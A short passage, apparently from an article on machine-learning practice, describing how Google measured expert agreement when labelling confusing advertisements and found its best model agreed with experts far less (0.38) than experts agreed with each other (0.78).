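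To address this, Google used experts and measured how often they agreed. Their agreement was about 0.8 on advertisements chosen for being confusing, which suggests that trained people can judge many borderline cases consistently. The team planned to stop labelling once the model agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other, because further labels would then mostly teach it the quirks of individual experts. No model reached that level. On the harder task, the best model's agreement with the experts was 0.38, compared with 0.78 among the experts themselves, so disagreement between the experts was not what limited the model.
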